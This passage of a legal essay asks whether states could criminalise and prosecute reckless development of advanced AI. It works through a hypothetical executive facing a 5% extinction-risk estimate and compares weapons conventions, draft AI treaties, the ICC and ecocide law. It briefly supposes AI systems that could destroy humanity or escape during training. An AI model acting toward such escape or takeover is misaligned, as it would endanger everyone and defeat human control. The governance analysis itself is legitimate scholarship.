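But the convention requires a harmful purpose. It covers damaging a nuclear facility in a way that "releases or risks the release" of radioactive material, so risk is enough for that part of the offence. The attacker must still intend to cause death or damage, or to coerce somebody. The convention does not cover a power station manager who switches off the cooling pumps to save money, knowing that the reactor might melt down. The chief executive is much more like this manager than like the bomb-maker.

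An older treaty, from 1980, comes closer to covering recklessness. It applies to people who intentionally handle nuclear material without lawful authority in a way that "causes or is likely to cause" death or serious injury. On a natural reading, they need not intend the harm. But a 5% chance of harm is hardly "likely", and State A could argue that its company has lawful authority to train the system.

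States accepted the 2005 convention only on the condition that it excluded their own arsenals. It does not cover the official activities of armed forces where other rules of international law already govern those activities, and it does not address whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons. The exemption also covers people who support the armed forces and are under their formal command. An AI treaty with the same wording would probably exempt a military laboratory and contractors under military command, but not a company that only sold its system to a defence ministry.

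Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, whether or not it has joined a weapons treaty. The Security Council adopted it in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. According to Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, the Council could impose binding rules because it had found that the spread of these weapons threatened international peace. Every member must therefore "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against private weapons programmes.

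A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 would oblige State A to forbid the project, and would largely satisfy Heller's test that every state must have a duty to criminalise the act. But it would not let State B try the chief executive. The commentary on the Harvard Sussex draft notes that Resolution 1540 contains nothing on jurisdiction or extradition. A government can therefore comply by punishing only what happens on its own territory.

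The resolution also covers only "non-State actors", which it defines as people or entities not acting under the lawful authority of any state. If an AI resolution used the same definition, State A could exempt the company by licensing it, much as governments once licensed privateers. If State A had never considered the project, the company's position would be less certain, because failing to ban a project is not obviously the same as authorizing it.

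### The treaty that nobody adopted

The Harvard Sussex draft is the best model for State B. The biologist Matthew Meselson and the chemical weapons expert Julian Perry Robinson led the project, which began in 1996, to fill a gap in the 1972 and 1993 treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. In *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons*, Meselson and Robinson (2004) explain that neither treaty requires a member to prosecute foreigners on its territory who committed weapons offences elsewhere. They describe a visitor who ordered the production of biological weapons in another country, where the government has done nothing about it. The law of the country being visited would generally not cover such a person. The chief executive at State B's airport is in the same position, except that weapons are not involved.

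The case of Frans van Anraat shows how narrow the existing law was. Van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Iraq chemicals that it turned into poison gas, and a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes. The court had jurisdiction because he was Dutch, and he had assisted a war crime because Iraq used the gas in its war with Iran. If he had been a foreigner and Iraq had never used the gas, a prosecutor would have had much weaker grounds for charging him.

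The Harvard Sussex draft convention makes it a crime to develop a biological or chemical weapon. The offender must act "knowingly" but need not plan to use the weapon. Acting in an official capacity, under orders or in accordance with national law is no defence, so the crime covers government scientists as well as terrorists. According to its commentary, heads of state and certain senior officials would still have immunity while in office.

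The drafters were not entirely consistent about which states could try someone who developed a weapon but did not use it. The draft requires member states to establish jurisdiction over any of its offences when the suspect is in their territory and they do not extradite. Meselson and Robinson read this as covering all suspects, whatever their nationality and wherever they acted. But the commentary treats universal jurisdiction as compulsory only for the use of weapons, and says that this clause adds no new ground of jurisdiction. Meselson and Robinson's reading is more natural, because the clause closely follows the wording of the Torture Convention. An AI treaty should settle the point expressly, because defendants would be charged only with development.

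The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and later that year the British government said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. No group of states has adopted the draft.

Three features of the draft would be difficult to copy for AI. The first is that it built on existing law. When drafting began, nearly all governments had already promised not to make these weapons, so the draft only had to extend a ban on states to individuals. The Cambridge workshop discussed whether consistency required a similar crime for nuclear weapons, and one answer was that no comparable treaty outlawed them. AI is now in that position, so an AI treaty would have to create both the prohibition and the crime.

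The draft also defines a biological weapon by its purpose. It covers germs of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, which protects vaccine makers and keeps the definition current when somebody invents a new germ. The chief executive's purpose is peaceful, so the same test would lead to an acquittal, and an AI offence has to depend instead on how dangerous the system is.

Finally, the draft gives a defence to people who "reasonably believed" that the convention did not prohibit their conduct. This is fair to a laboratory assistant who thinks the work is for a vaccine. In an AI case, it would probably become the chief executive's main defence, because experts disagree so much about which risks are acceptable.

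Two smaller lessons apply more easily to AI. Weapons treaties ban development but permit research. The commentary admits that this distinction may make little technological sense, but says that in practice a project's equipment and methods can show whether it is research or development. For AI, the start of a very large training run is a better marker of development than most. The drafters also refused to set a minimum quantity, because anyone who stayed just below it would escape the ban. A limit on computing power or capability would have the same weakness if it were the only test.

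### A model clause

Combining this pattern with the improvements to the ecocide and postericide drafts gives a clause along these lines:

1. A person with authority to start, continue or stop the development of an AI system commits an offence if they (a) go ahead knowing of a risk that the system will kill a large part of humanity, when a reasonable person would consider the risk unjustified in view of the number of people it could kill; or (b) go ahead with a system above the limit in the annex without the required risk assessment, or conceal its results.
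2. It is no defence that the person acted for a state, or that the law of the place of development allowed the work.
3. Each member shall make this offence a crime and give its courts jurisdiction over it when it takes place on the member's territory or when a national of the member commits it.
4. Each member shall also give its courts jurisdiction over any suspect who is present on its territory and whom it does not extradite, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the development took place.
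5. A member that finds a suspect on its territory shall investigate immediately, keep the suspect available for trial if the evidence warrants it, and inform the suspect's own state and the state where the development took place.
6. The member shall then extradite the suspect to a state whose law punishes the offence and whose courts can try it, or submit the case to its own prosecutors without delay.
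7. These rules apply only to conduct after the treaty has entered into force for the member holding the suspect.

Paragraph 1(a) has no numerical threshold, so a company cannot avoid it by training a system just below the size set in the annex. Paragraph 1(b) applies only above a threshold, so that makers of simple chatbots do not need a formal assessment of whether their systems might cause a catastrophe. Paragraph 2 covers state programmes, as the Harvard Sussex draft does. This would make governments less willing to accept the treaty, but with the exemption in Resolution 1540, any government could protect its companies by granting them a licence.

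### State A has joined

Suppose that the treaty was in force for both states before the training began. State A should then have made the project a crime. In the hypothetical case it has not, so it is in breach, as Senegal was until 2007. Its failure does not protect the chief executive in State B, because State A agreed by joining the treaty that other members could try its nationals.

Once the chief executive lands, State B's police must secure the evidence of the 5% estimate, and State B must notify State A. If State A requests extradition, State B must check whether State A could hold a trial. A law that State A passes after the arrest may not be enough. Senegal amended its constitution so that it could try Habré for acts that were already crimes under international law, but a West African regional court still ruled that only a special international court could try him without breaking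 the ban on retroactive punishment. State A would find a retroactive law against AI development even harder to justify. State B is the better place for the trial because it passed its statute in time.

State B also could no longer lawfully release the chief executive in exchange for a share in the system, because that would breach a duty it owes to every other member. Its prosecutors could still decide the evidence was too weak, but they would have to treat the case like any other serious crime.

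The treaty would be useful even if the chief executive never travelled. State A would then be the member with a suspect on its territory, and after *Belgium v. Senegal* any other member could take it to the International Court of Justice for failing to act, if the treaty gave the court jurisdiction. Most treaties of this kind let members opt out of the court's jurisdiction when they join, although the Harvard Sussex draft would have allowed no reservations.

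### State A has stayed out

If State A is not a member, it has no duty to ban the project, hand over the chief executive or help with the investigation. Somebody at the Cambridge workshop asked whether members could demand that a non-member extradite its own citizens, and was told that this would exceed the usual reach of international law. Most of the staff, emails and safety tests would be in State A, so police in State B might have little more than the chief executive's phone and laptop, unless a former employee was willing to testify.

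State B must still act, because it promised the other members that it would submit such cases for prosecution whatever the suspect's nationality. They can complain if it releases the chief executive without doing so. If State B prosecutes, State A will protest that it never consented, and can add that nobody has tried a non-party's national under such a treaty for running a business that was lawful at home. State B could answer with Scharf's argument, but State A's objection seems stronger, at least until more states have accepted trials of this kind.

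State B's position is much stronger if part of the project took place in a member state. If the company rented a data centre in State D, which has joined, State D could prosecute on the ordinary ground of territory, and State B could extradite the chief executive there. On the borrowing theory, State B could also rely on State D's jurisdiction and hold the trial itself. The same would be true on the ground of nationality if the chief executive were a citizen of State D as well as State A. A treaty with twenty members whose members hosted most of the world's large data centres would therefore reach more developers than one with a hundred members that hosted none.

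The members could also try to give State B its own ground for jurisdiction. At the workshop, one participant suggested that the weapons treaty should declare violations a danger to all states, so that each member could claim to be protecting its own vital interests. Others objected that almost any government can call something a security threat, and that other countries already resented how far American laws reached abroad. They preferred to rely on the victims' human rights. The first suggestion is more attractive for AI than it was for chemical weapons, because a system that could kill most of humanity threatens everyone, while a nerve gas factory mainly threatens its neighbours. Such a declaration would not bind State A, but it would show that many governments were willing to invoke the protection of vital interests against people who knowingly risk harm, as well as those who intend it.

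## Criminal penalties in draft treaties on advanced AI

Campaigners for a treaty on advanced AI have drafted bans much stricter than the model clause, but they have paid little attention to criminal law. Three drafts from 2023 and 2025 would require members to ban the most dangerous AI development, and two would also require them to punish some of the research behind it. None provides for universal jurisdiction or a duty to extradite or prosecute, so if one of them came into force, State B would have hardly any more authority to try the chief executive than it has now.

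### Three drafts

Miotti (2023) proposed the earliest of these drafts in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The drafts measure compute, the processing power that goes into an AI system, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Members of Miotti's treaty would prohibit the development, possession and use, civilian or military, of any system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to develop. Developers of systems that took between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. Members would also ban human-level AI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people in most or all domains, however little compute it needed. Each member would take "appropriate measures" to enforce these rules, but the draft has no clause on penalties.

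The second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. That November, their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, published a closely related text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It keeps most of the articles but changes who is in charge. The book's treaty creates an international agency whose 15-member council usually decides by majority, whereas Scher and colleagues start with a council of the United States and China and give each a veto. In both texts, the drafters warn that they are "not well-versed in international law",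 so a missing clause may be an oversight rather than a decision.

| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Human-level AI and superintelligence | Superintelligence | Superintelligence |
| Limit on compute | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP for a training run, 10^23 for further training of an existing model | The same |
| Lower threshold for oversight | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
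| Penalties | Left to each member | Each member must punish restricted research at home | The same |
| Universal jurisdiction | No | No | No |
| Duty to extradite or prosecute | No | No | No |

### Penalties at home

Article IX of both 2025 drafts requires each member to have an agency that will "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from restricted research. Restricted research includes work on more efficient ways of training general-purpose systems, better AI chips and alternatives to machine learning. The penalties must be proportionate and severe enough to deter, and members must pass any laws they need.

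The clause does not mention prison, so a member could comply by imposing heavy fines. Scher and colleagues point to a harsher model, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which allowed the death penalty for passing on nuclear secrets with treasonous intent. The clause covers research, not training. A separate article obliges members to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP but does not mention penalties. A government would probably want to punish such runs, though it could also stop them by cutting off the electricity.

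No natural reading of "domestic" researcher covers a foreign executive on a short visit to State B. The draft borrows much from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, including its surprise inspections, but omits its rule that members must apply their criminal law to their own nationals anywhere in the world. Members would have to prevent dangerous development "within their borders and jurisdictions", and a generous reader could stretch "jurisdictions" to cover nationals abroad. Otherwise, a citizen of a member state could move to State A and train the system there without breaking any law the treaty required.

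Scher and colleagues consider projects that cross borders, such as one in which a company in one country hires somebody in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft treaty would prohibit members from permitting banned research or helping with it by funding, hosting or supervising it, so each of the three countries would have to stop the part on its own soil. This is sensible, but it works only if all three have joined, and it gives none of them authority over the whole project.

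Suppose that State A joins, bans the project and charges the chief executive, who escapes to State B. Neither draft obliges State B to send the executive back or hold a trial, even if State B is also a member. Treaties on hijacking and torture have imposed that duty for decades. Its absence from these drafts is odd, because the drafters think the conduct could kill everyone.

The 2025 drafts come closest to universal jurisdiction in a footnote, which suggests that members might extend crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". If states generally accepted this extension, State B could prosecute. It is less clear that the chief executive would be guilty. An executive whose company openly aims at superintelligence is deliberately seeking to develop it. But "at the expense of" could mean either that people bear the danger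 or that the developer wants them to suffer, and on the second reading the court would have to acquit.

### Action against states that stay out

Both 2025 drafts also cover states that have not joined, such as State A. Members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" that other members take against the development of superintelligence in non-party states. MIRI's *Summary* of the later draft explains that this does not oblige members to enforce the ban on non-party states. A member can comply simply by not impeding the measures others take.

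This clause could help State B somewhat. Because a prosecution is meant partly to dissuade other developers, State B could call the trial a reasonable measure and ask fellow members not to obstruct it, since they would have agreed in advance to tolerate such measures. But if the chief executive were in State D, another member, State D could refuse to extradite and say that it was only declining to assist, not obstructing the trial. State A would not be bound by the clause and could object as strongly as before.

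The drafts go much further in authorizing force. Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside a member state, is working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. These actions include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, sanctions and visa bans come first. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence, although State A would certainly deny that training an AI system counts as an armed attack. A member would therefore have fairly detailed rules for bombing State A's data centre but none for prosecuting the person who ordered the training.

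State B might argue that the arrest itself is a protective action, since the list of measures is open-ended and detaining the chief executive could well interrupt the training. But protective actions must be limited to prevention and must stop once the threat has gone. They might justify holding the executive while the training continued, but not a ten-year sentence for starting it. Visa bans would even make an arrest harder by keeping the executive out of State B.

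The drafters probably had two reasons for neglecting criminal law. Their main models are nuclear arms control agreements, in which governments monitor each other. They also believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could cause human extinction, after which no one could hold a trial. However, an endangerment offence applies before the disaster. The prospect of prison might persuade an executive to stop while the system was still in training, at a far lower cost than an airstrike and without the risk of war.

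The drafts' whistleblower protections would greatly help a prosecutor. Members must protect people who in good faith report violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. They must offer these people and their families asylum and treat as void any confidentiality agreement that forbids the report. An employee of the company could therefore bring the 5% estimate to State B and stay there. Members must also shield whistleblowers from retaliatory criminal charges, which should reassure junior staff who fear that reporting the project would incriminate them.

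### Pearce on the International Criminal Court

Pearce sees a weakness in modelling an AI treaty on weapons treaties, which mainly bind governments, because private companies are likely to do most AI development. He argues that drafters should also study the International Criminal Court, the leading institution for enforcing international obligations on individuals, and learn from its rules and its political troubles over sovereignty and regional bias. He does not propose that the court prosecute AI developers.

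One of those rules is complementarity, under which the court acts only if national authorities are inactive, or are unwilling or unable to deal with the case genuinely. An AI treaty with this rule would leave most cases to the developer's own country. The rule works best when every member has the same crime in its own law, because a country without that crime, such as State A, would have nothing to investigate.

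Pearce also recommends the court's rules on cooperation, which require members to arrest and surrender suspects and to supply evidence. The data centre, the developers and the company may be in different countries, so a court that could not compel each country to help would be ineffective. The three drafts provide for sharing information about chips and training runs, but have no comparable rules on suspects and evidence for a criminal trial.

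His third concern is what he calls the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". A company might do forbidden work in a permissive country and then profit from it in a strict one, whose regulators could not be expected to check the company's conduct worldwide. The strict country can address part of this problem without universal jurisdiction by banning the finished system from its own market, since the sale would take place on its territory. But a market ban does little to reduce the danger from a system that might escape during training.

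Pearce also has reservations. The court tries people, whereas an AI treaty would mostly need to regulate companies. This is less of an obstacle for State B, because many national courts can convict companies. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an international court, also convicted a media company of contempt in 2016 and fined it €6,000. Pearce doubts that states would accept an international criminal court for AI developers, but he would still want an AI treaty to have some penalty, like those in the European Union's AI Act, which allows fines for prohibited AI practices of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Such fines suit companies better than a criminal trial does, but a rich company may treat a fine as a business cost, whereas a chief executive sentenced to prison would have to serve the sentence personally.

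Two other international lawyers, Koh and Walton (2026), have since argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about AI make it urgent to regulate the technology through international law. Harold Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, so support for regulation extends beyond AI safety campaigners. The warnings are also safer to use as a reason to make law than as evidence against the people who gave them, because the case for a law does not depend on what any one executive privately believed. But regulation need not involve criminal law, and anyone drafting an offence must still decide what a prosecutor has to prove.

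### Defining the offence by outcome or by conduct

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition describes exactly what the drafters fear, but a prosecutor could almost never prove that a system met it, because nobody can safely test whether a system would succeed in destroying humanity. The prosecutor could show that the system had passed tests of particular skills, such as designing a virus or breaking into secure computers, but the defence would answer that these skills fall far short of the ability to destroy humanity.

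Miotti's definition of human-level AI is easier to test, because it compares the system with people on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". But each side in a court case could choose different tasks for the comparison.

The drafts also forbid members to "seek to develop" superintelligence. If a national law applied the same words to individuals, a prosecutor would not need to show that anyone had finished a system, and a company's advertising of superintelligence as its goal would serve as evidence. Its competitors would soon start describing their own goal in other terms.

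Compute is much easier to prove, and no expert on extinction would have to testify. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. A court can estimate the compute from the number of chips, the electricity bills and the company's own logs. At the speed the draft assumes, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would pass the 10^24 limit in less than three hours. If the chief executive's company used that many for 60 days, it would use about 500 times the limit.

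Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development of the most advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, inspectors and prosecutors would have much of the same evidence when enforcing rules about conduct.

But a limit on compute can lead courts to convict the wrong person. Suppose a treaty makes it an offence to train a system with more than 10^24 FLOP. A weather institute uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a system that can only predict the weather, while a start-up uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train a general-purpose system. The start-up has found a training method 27 times as efficient as those of 2025, so its system is as capable as one that would have needed about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by the older methods. A court would convict the institute's director and acquit the start-up's founder. If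 the offence were instead building superintelligence, the court would acquit the director, but the prosecutor probably could not get the founder convicted either.

The start-up's discovery is more plausible than it sounds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years.

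The 2025 drafts try to correct both mistakes. The institute could have applied for an exemption, so its director would be guilty of failing to apply, like a pilot who flies safely without a licence. The start-up would have had to report its run in advance because the run used more than 10^22 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, it would also have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could have used only methods on an approved list. The founder would therefore have broken the rules. Under Miotti's draft, the start-up could have gone ahead if it followed the required safeguards.

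Better methods would eventually make these corrections inadequate too. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a run just below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody has to report, could in a little over six years produce a model that matches one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. The drafters have two answers, and each creates a problem for criminal law.

The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, for 30 days, if waiting would be dangerous. Inspectors can work with a limit that changes overnight, but a developer should not become a criminal because the limit dropped during a run that was lawful when it began. A fair offence would require notice and a short time to stop, and would apply only to developers who carried on after that.

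The second answer is the ban on research into better training methods, which extends to publishing and teaching it. If every state could prosecute that offence, a professor in State A could publish a paper that was legal at home and face arrest when visiting State B. Even people who are very worried about AI might find this excessive. Members could punish banned research on their own territory without giving one another jurisdiction over foreign academics.

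Scher and colleagues also connect the two kinds of definition with a presumption. Under their Article II, anybody who exceeds the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The book's treaty has the same rule. Between governments, the rule is useful because it stops a state from excusing a huge secret training run by claiming it was for weather forecasts. In a criminal trial, it would be unfair to the institute's director, who really was forecasting the weather. The Rome Statute forbids reversing the burden of proof, and the European Court of Human Rights allows presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits. A court could reasonably require the director to explain the run, but it should be able to accept a good explanation.

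Using the compute limit to define an international crime would make the offence easier to prove, but less like the crimes that every state may try. The drafters deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect systems to be dangerous, to leave a margin for error. According to MIRI, developers had by 2025 already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed limit. A developer who slightly exceeded 10^24 FLOP would break a sensible safety rule but, by the drafters' own account, would probably not have endangered humanity. That is a good reason for a domestic penalty, but a poor reason for a state with no connection to the case to put the developer on trial.

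The model clause can accommodate this if its members treat two kinds of offence differently. Each member would punish unlicensed or unassessed runs on its own territory, as the 2025 drafts require for restricted research. Members would give one another jurisdiction over foreign suspects only for knowingly taking an unjustified risk of catastrophe, or for concealing an assessment that revealed such a risk. State B could then try the chief executive, who knew of the 5% estimate, but not the weather institute's director.

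The start-up's founder might avoid punishment by never asking how dangerous the system was, unless members required the model clause's risk assessment for every run above 10^22 FLOP instead of 10^24. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP in about a week, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The lower threshold would therefore also cover many academics, most of whom would be doing harmless work and would need a short form for declaring that.

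## Getting states to adopt a new international crime

State B gains no authority over the chief executive until other governments accept the offence, however carefully State B's parliament drafts it. They could do so by writing a new convention, amending the Rome Statute or coming to treat the offence as customary law.

| Route | What it takes | Whom it binds | What State B's courts gain |
|---|---|---|---|
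| New convention | Usually two thirds of the states at the negotiating conference, then a fixed number of ratifications | States that join | Power to try suspects found in State B, if the text provides for it |
| Amendment to the Rome Statute | 84 of the court's 125 members, if they cannot reach consensus | Members that ratify it | Nothing directly |
| Custom | A general practice that states regard as law | All states except persistent objectors | Universal jurisdiction, if state practice supports it |

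### Amending the Rome Statute

Any member of the International Criminal Court may propose an amendment to its statute. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority, which the Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* calls a high threshold. Under Article 121, a change to the list of crimes then applies only to members that ratify it. If a member does not ratify, the court may not try the new crime when that member's nationals commit it or when it takes place on that member's territory. Most other amendments bind every member once seven eighths of them (110) have ratified.

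Article 121 protects members that reject a new crime but does not mention states outside the court. If a Briton and an American trained a dangerous system together in a French data centre, and France had ratified an AI crime but Britain, also a member, had not, the court could apparently try the American but not the Briton. When the members added some war crimes in 2010, they avoided this odd result by declaring that states outside the court would have the same protection as members that had not ratified. They would probably face strong pressure to do the same for AI.

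An amendment would help State B's courts only indirectly. Many countries copy the statute's crimes into national law and let their courts try those crimes wherever they occur, and a customary rule could develop from that practice.

### Fast custom and persistent objection

Customary law can form without a vote, and some lawyers think it can form very quickly. Michael Scharf argues in *Customary International Law in Times of Fundamental Change* (2013) that it normally takes decades to form, but that a war or a new technology can shorten this to a few years. He calls these periods "Grotian moments". One of his examples is Nuremberg, where the judges gave their verdict in October 1946 and the UN General Assembly affirmed the tribunal's principles that December. Another is outer space. The Soviet Union flew Sputnik over many countries in 1957 without their permission, hardly any government protested,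 and by 1963 the General Assembly had declared space free for every state to explore.

In both examples the most powerful governments wanted the rule. The Allies had set up the tribunal, and both superpowers wanted to fly satellites. A rule against reckless AI development would instead restrict the countries that are furthest ahead.

Those countries could also try to stay outside the rule. A state can escape a customary rule if it objects clearly and repeatedly while the rule is still forming. In 1951 the International Court of Justice held that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of enclosed bays could not bind Norway, which had always opposed it. State A could therefore protest as soon as State B passed its statute, repeat the protest whenever the subject came up, and argue that the new rule gave State B no rights against it. The objection would fail if it came after the rule had formed,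 or if the rule became peremptory, like the prohibition of genocide.

### Aggression after Nuremberg

Aggression is the most useful precedent because, like an AI crime, it covers decisions that governments regard as national policy. Only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The Nuremberg judges convicted German leaders of it in 1946. The UN General Assembly adopted a definition in 1974, but intended it to guide the Security Council in dealing with states. In 1998, the Rome Statute listed aggression among the International Criminal Court's crimes but left the definition for later. The court's member states agreed on one at Kampala, Uganda, in 2010, 64 years after the Nuremberg judgment, and later allowed the court to apply it from July 2018.

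They also limited the court's power much more tightly than for the other core crimes. Unless the Security Council refers the situation, the court may not try aggression committed by nationals of a non-party state or on its territory. Members may opt out in advance. In 2017 the members added that, without a referral, the court would have no power over nationals of members that had not ratified the amendment. Britain and France had pressed for this interpretation. The Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025) records that 49 of the 125 members had ratified by July 2025 and that the court had never opened an investigation into aggression.

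Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the members a strong reason to relax these limits. In April 2025 Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed letting the court act if either the state where the aggression took place or the accused's own state had accepted its jurisdiction. According to the Coalition for the ICC's *Bridging the Jurisdictional Gap*, the members' Working Group on Amendments met at least monthly from January, with many members seeing a gap in the court's jurisdiction and others defending the balance they had struck in 2010 and 2017. In July they postponed the decision to a special session in 2029.

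Even the more generous rule would be of little help in prosecuting an AI crime. The victim's consent can give the court jurisdiction over an invasion because an invasion takes place partly on the victim's territory. But a training run may take place entirely in State A, with no effects yet in the countries it endangers.

States might still accept an AI crime more readily than the crime of aggression, because the first defendants would probably be business executives, whom a government may protect less than its own president. This advantage shrinks if the government thinks its security depends on the company, and disappears if the offence also covers state laboratories, as the model clause does.

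### The cloning vote

States may broadly agree on a narrow ban and still fail to adopt a treaty, as happened with human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to negotiate a convention against reproductive cloning, meaning the creation of a cloned baby. Hardly any government defended the practice. But the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research, which Britain, Belgium and China wanted to keep legal.

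Neither side would accept the other's text. In November 2003 the Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and in March 2005 the Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on states to prohibit all human cloning incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, but governments that supported cloning research continued to permit it.

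Campaigners for an AI treaty could make the same mistake as the opponents of research cloning. Many governments might agree that nobody should knowingly run a 5% risk of killing most people. Far fewer would ban research into more efficient training, as some draft AI treaties do, and a convention that attempted both might fail because of the research ban. The campaigners would answer that a narrow ban is useless if better methods soon let anyone get round it. They may be right about safety, but the opponents of research cloning made roughly the same argument and ended up with no binding ban.

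### Ecocide after the December 2026 Assembly

Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed to the court's members in September 2024 that ecocide be made a crime, using the expert panel's definition. The Democratic Republic of Congo later backed them, according to *Ecocide Question* (Killean, Lentz and colleagues, 2026). Vanuatu presented the proposal at two meetings of the Working Group on Amendments in 2024, but in 2025 the group concentrated on the crime of aggression.

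The Assembly of States Parties, the members' governing body, met again from 30 November to 7 December 2026, but it had more urgent problems than ecocide. The meeting moved from New York to The Hague because of American sanctions on court officials and visa restrictions on some delegates (ICC, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*, 2026), and the organisers cut it from 11 days to 8 (Jimenez Martinez, *Governing Under Siege*, 2026). No public report shows that the Assembly adopted or voted on ecocide, so it apparently remains a proposal.

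Such proposals can wait a long time. In 2009 Mexico first asked the members to make the use of nuclear weapons a war crime, and it briefly introduced the amendment again in 2024, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024). Trinidad and Tobago, South Africa and Kenya also had amendments pending but chose not to present them. Amendments that succeed may still bind few states. In 2019 the members made it a war crime to starve civilians in a civil war. Hardly anybody defends this practice, but only 18 members had ratified the change by November 2024.

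Ecocide has advanced faster in national law. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Mauritius made it a crime in April 2026, punishable by up to ten years in prison, that Belgium's law took effect that September, and that Croatia's government sent a similar bill to parliament the same month. Jojo Mehta, who runs the campaign, told The Brussels Times that it had progressed "at rocket speed". She has a point. An almost unknown idea became a formal proposal within a few years, and national laws are the kind of state practice that a customary rule needs. State B's statute, by contrast, would be the first of its kind.

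Governments have been more cautious about the content. A Council of Europe convention on environmental crime, which opened for signature in December 2025, creates an especially serious offence for intentional acts that cause irreversible, extensive and substantial damage, though it does not use the word "ecocide". An AI offence copied from it would not apply to the chief executive, because it would require both intention and actual damage.

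Support also depends on what a government would lose if the crime were adopted. When states voted on recognising ecocide at a conservation congress in October 2025, the few opponents included the oil producers Oman, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. Eleven months later Norway, which has a large oil industry but none of the leading AI developers, joined Finland in leading 22 countries in a declaration that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

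### The crimes against humanity convention

The planned convention on crimes against humanity concerns conduct that courts have punished since Nuremberg. It should therefore be much easier to agree on than a convention on AI, but it has taken a long time:

- 2008: a group of academics and other experts starts work on a model treaty.
- 2014: the International Law Commission formally takes up the subject.
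- 2019: the Commission completes 15 draft articles, including a duty to extradite or prosecute.
- 4 December 2024: the General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/122, which sets up the negotiations.
- 19 to 30 January 2026: a preparatory committee holds its first session.
- 30 April 2026: the deadline passes for written amendments.
- 12 to 15 April 2027: the committee holds its second session.
- 2028 and 2029: governments negotiate the treaty at a conference, for three weeks each year.

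If the conference keeps to this timetable, governments will finish the text 21 years after the academics began, and they will still have to ratify it.

Much of the delay came from the legal committee's habit of acting only by consensus, which lets a few governments block a decision. Human Rights Watch says the committee moved forward only after Mexico introduced a resolution in 2022 and raised the possibility of a vote, which would have shown how few governments were opposed. Even Resolution 79/122 passed by consensus only because Russia dissociated itself from the text instead of blocking it.

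By October 2025 the opponents were outnumbered. Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026) counts ten hostile states among the 127 that spoke. Wetzel reports that more than 80 speakers took part in the next debate, in October 2026. But a minority can still use procedure to slow the work. Russia challenged the election of the Irish chair within five minutes of the start of the January session, and the committee needed until 27 January to choose its other officers. Russia's candidate lost, receiving 74 of the 83 votes needed. These disputes matter because the committee will adopt the conference's rules in April 2027, including how to make decisions when consensus fails. Viet Nam News' *Combating crimes against humanity must comply with UN Charter, int'l law* reports that China has insisted the preparatory talks are not formal treaty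 negotiations.

Governments have proposed many amendments to the draft convention on crimes against humanity. Lord, McInnes and colleagues (2026) count 64 in *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* The United Nations' *Proposals for amendments* now lists 66 submissions, some of them joint and some containing several changes, plus a late one from Romania. China and Russia made submissions, but the United States did not. Sadat (2026) explains in *Introduction to the Work of the ABILA Study Group* that the conference will negotiate from these proposals and the Commission's draft.

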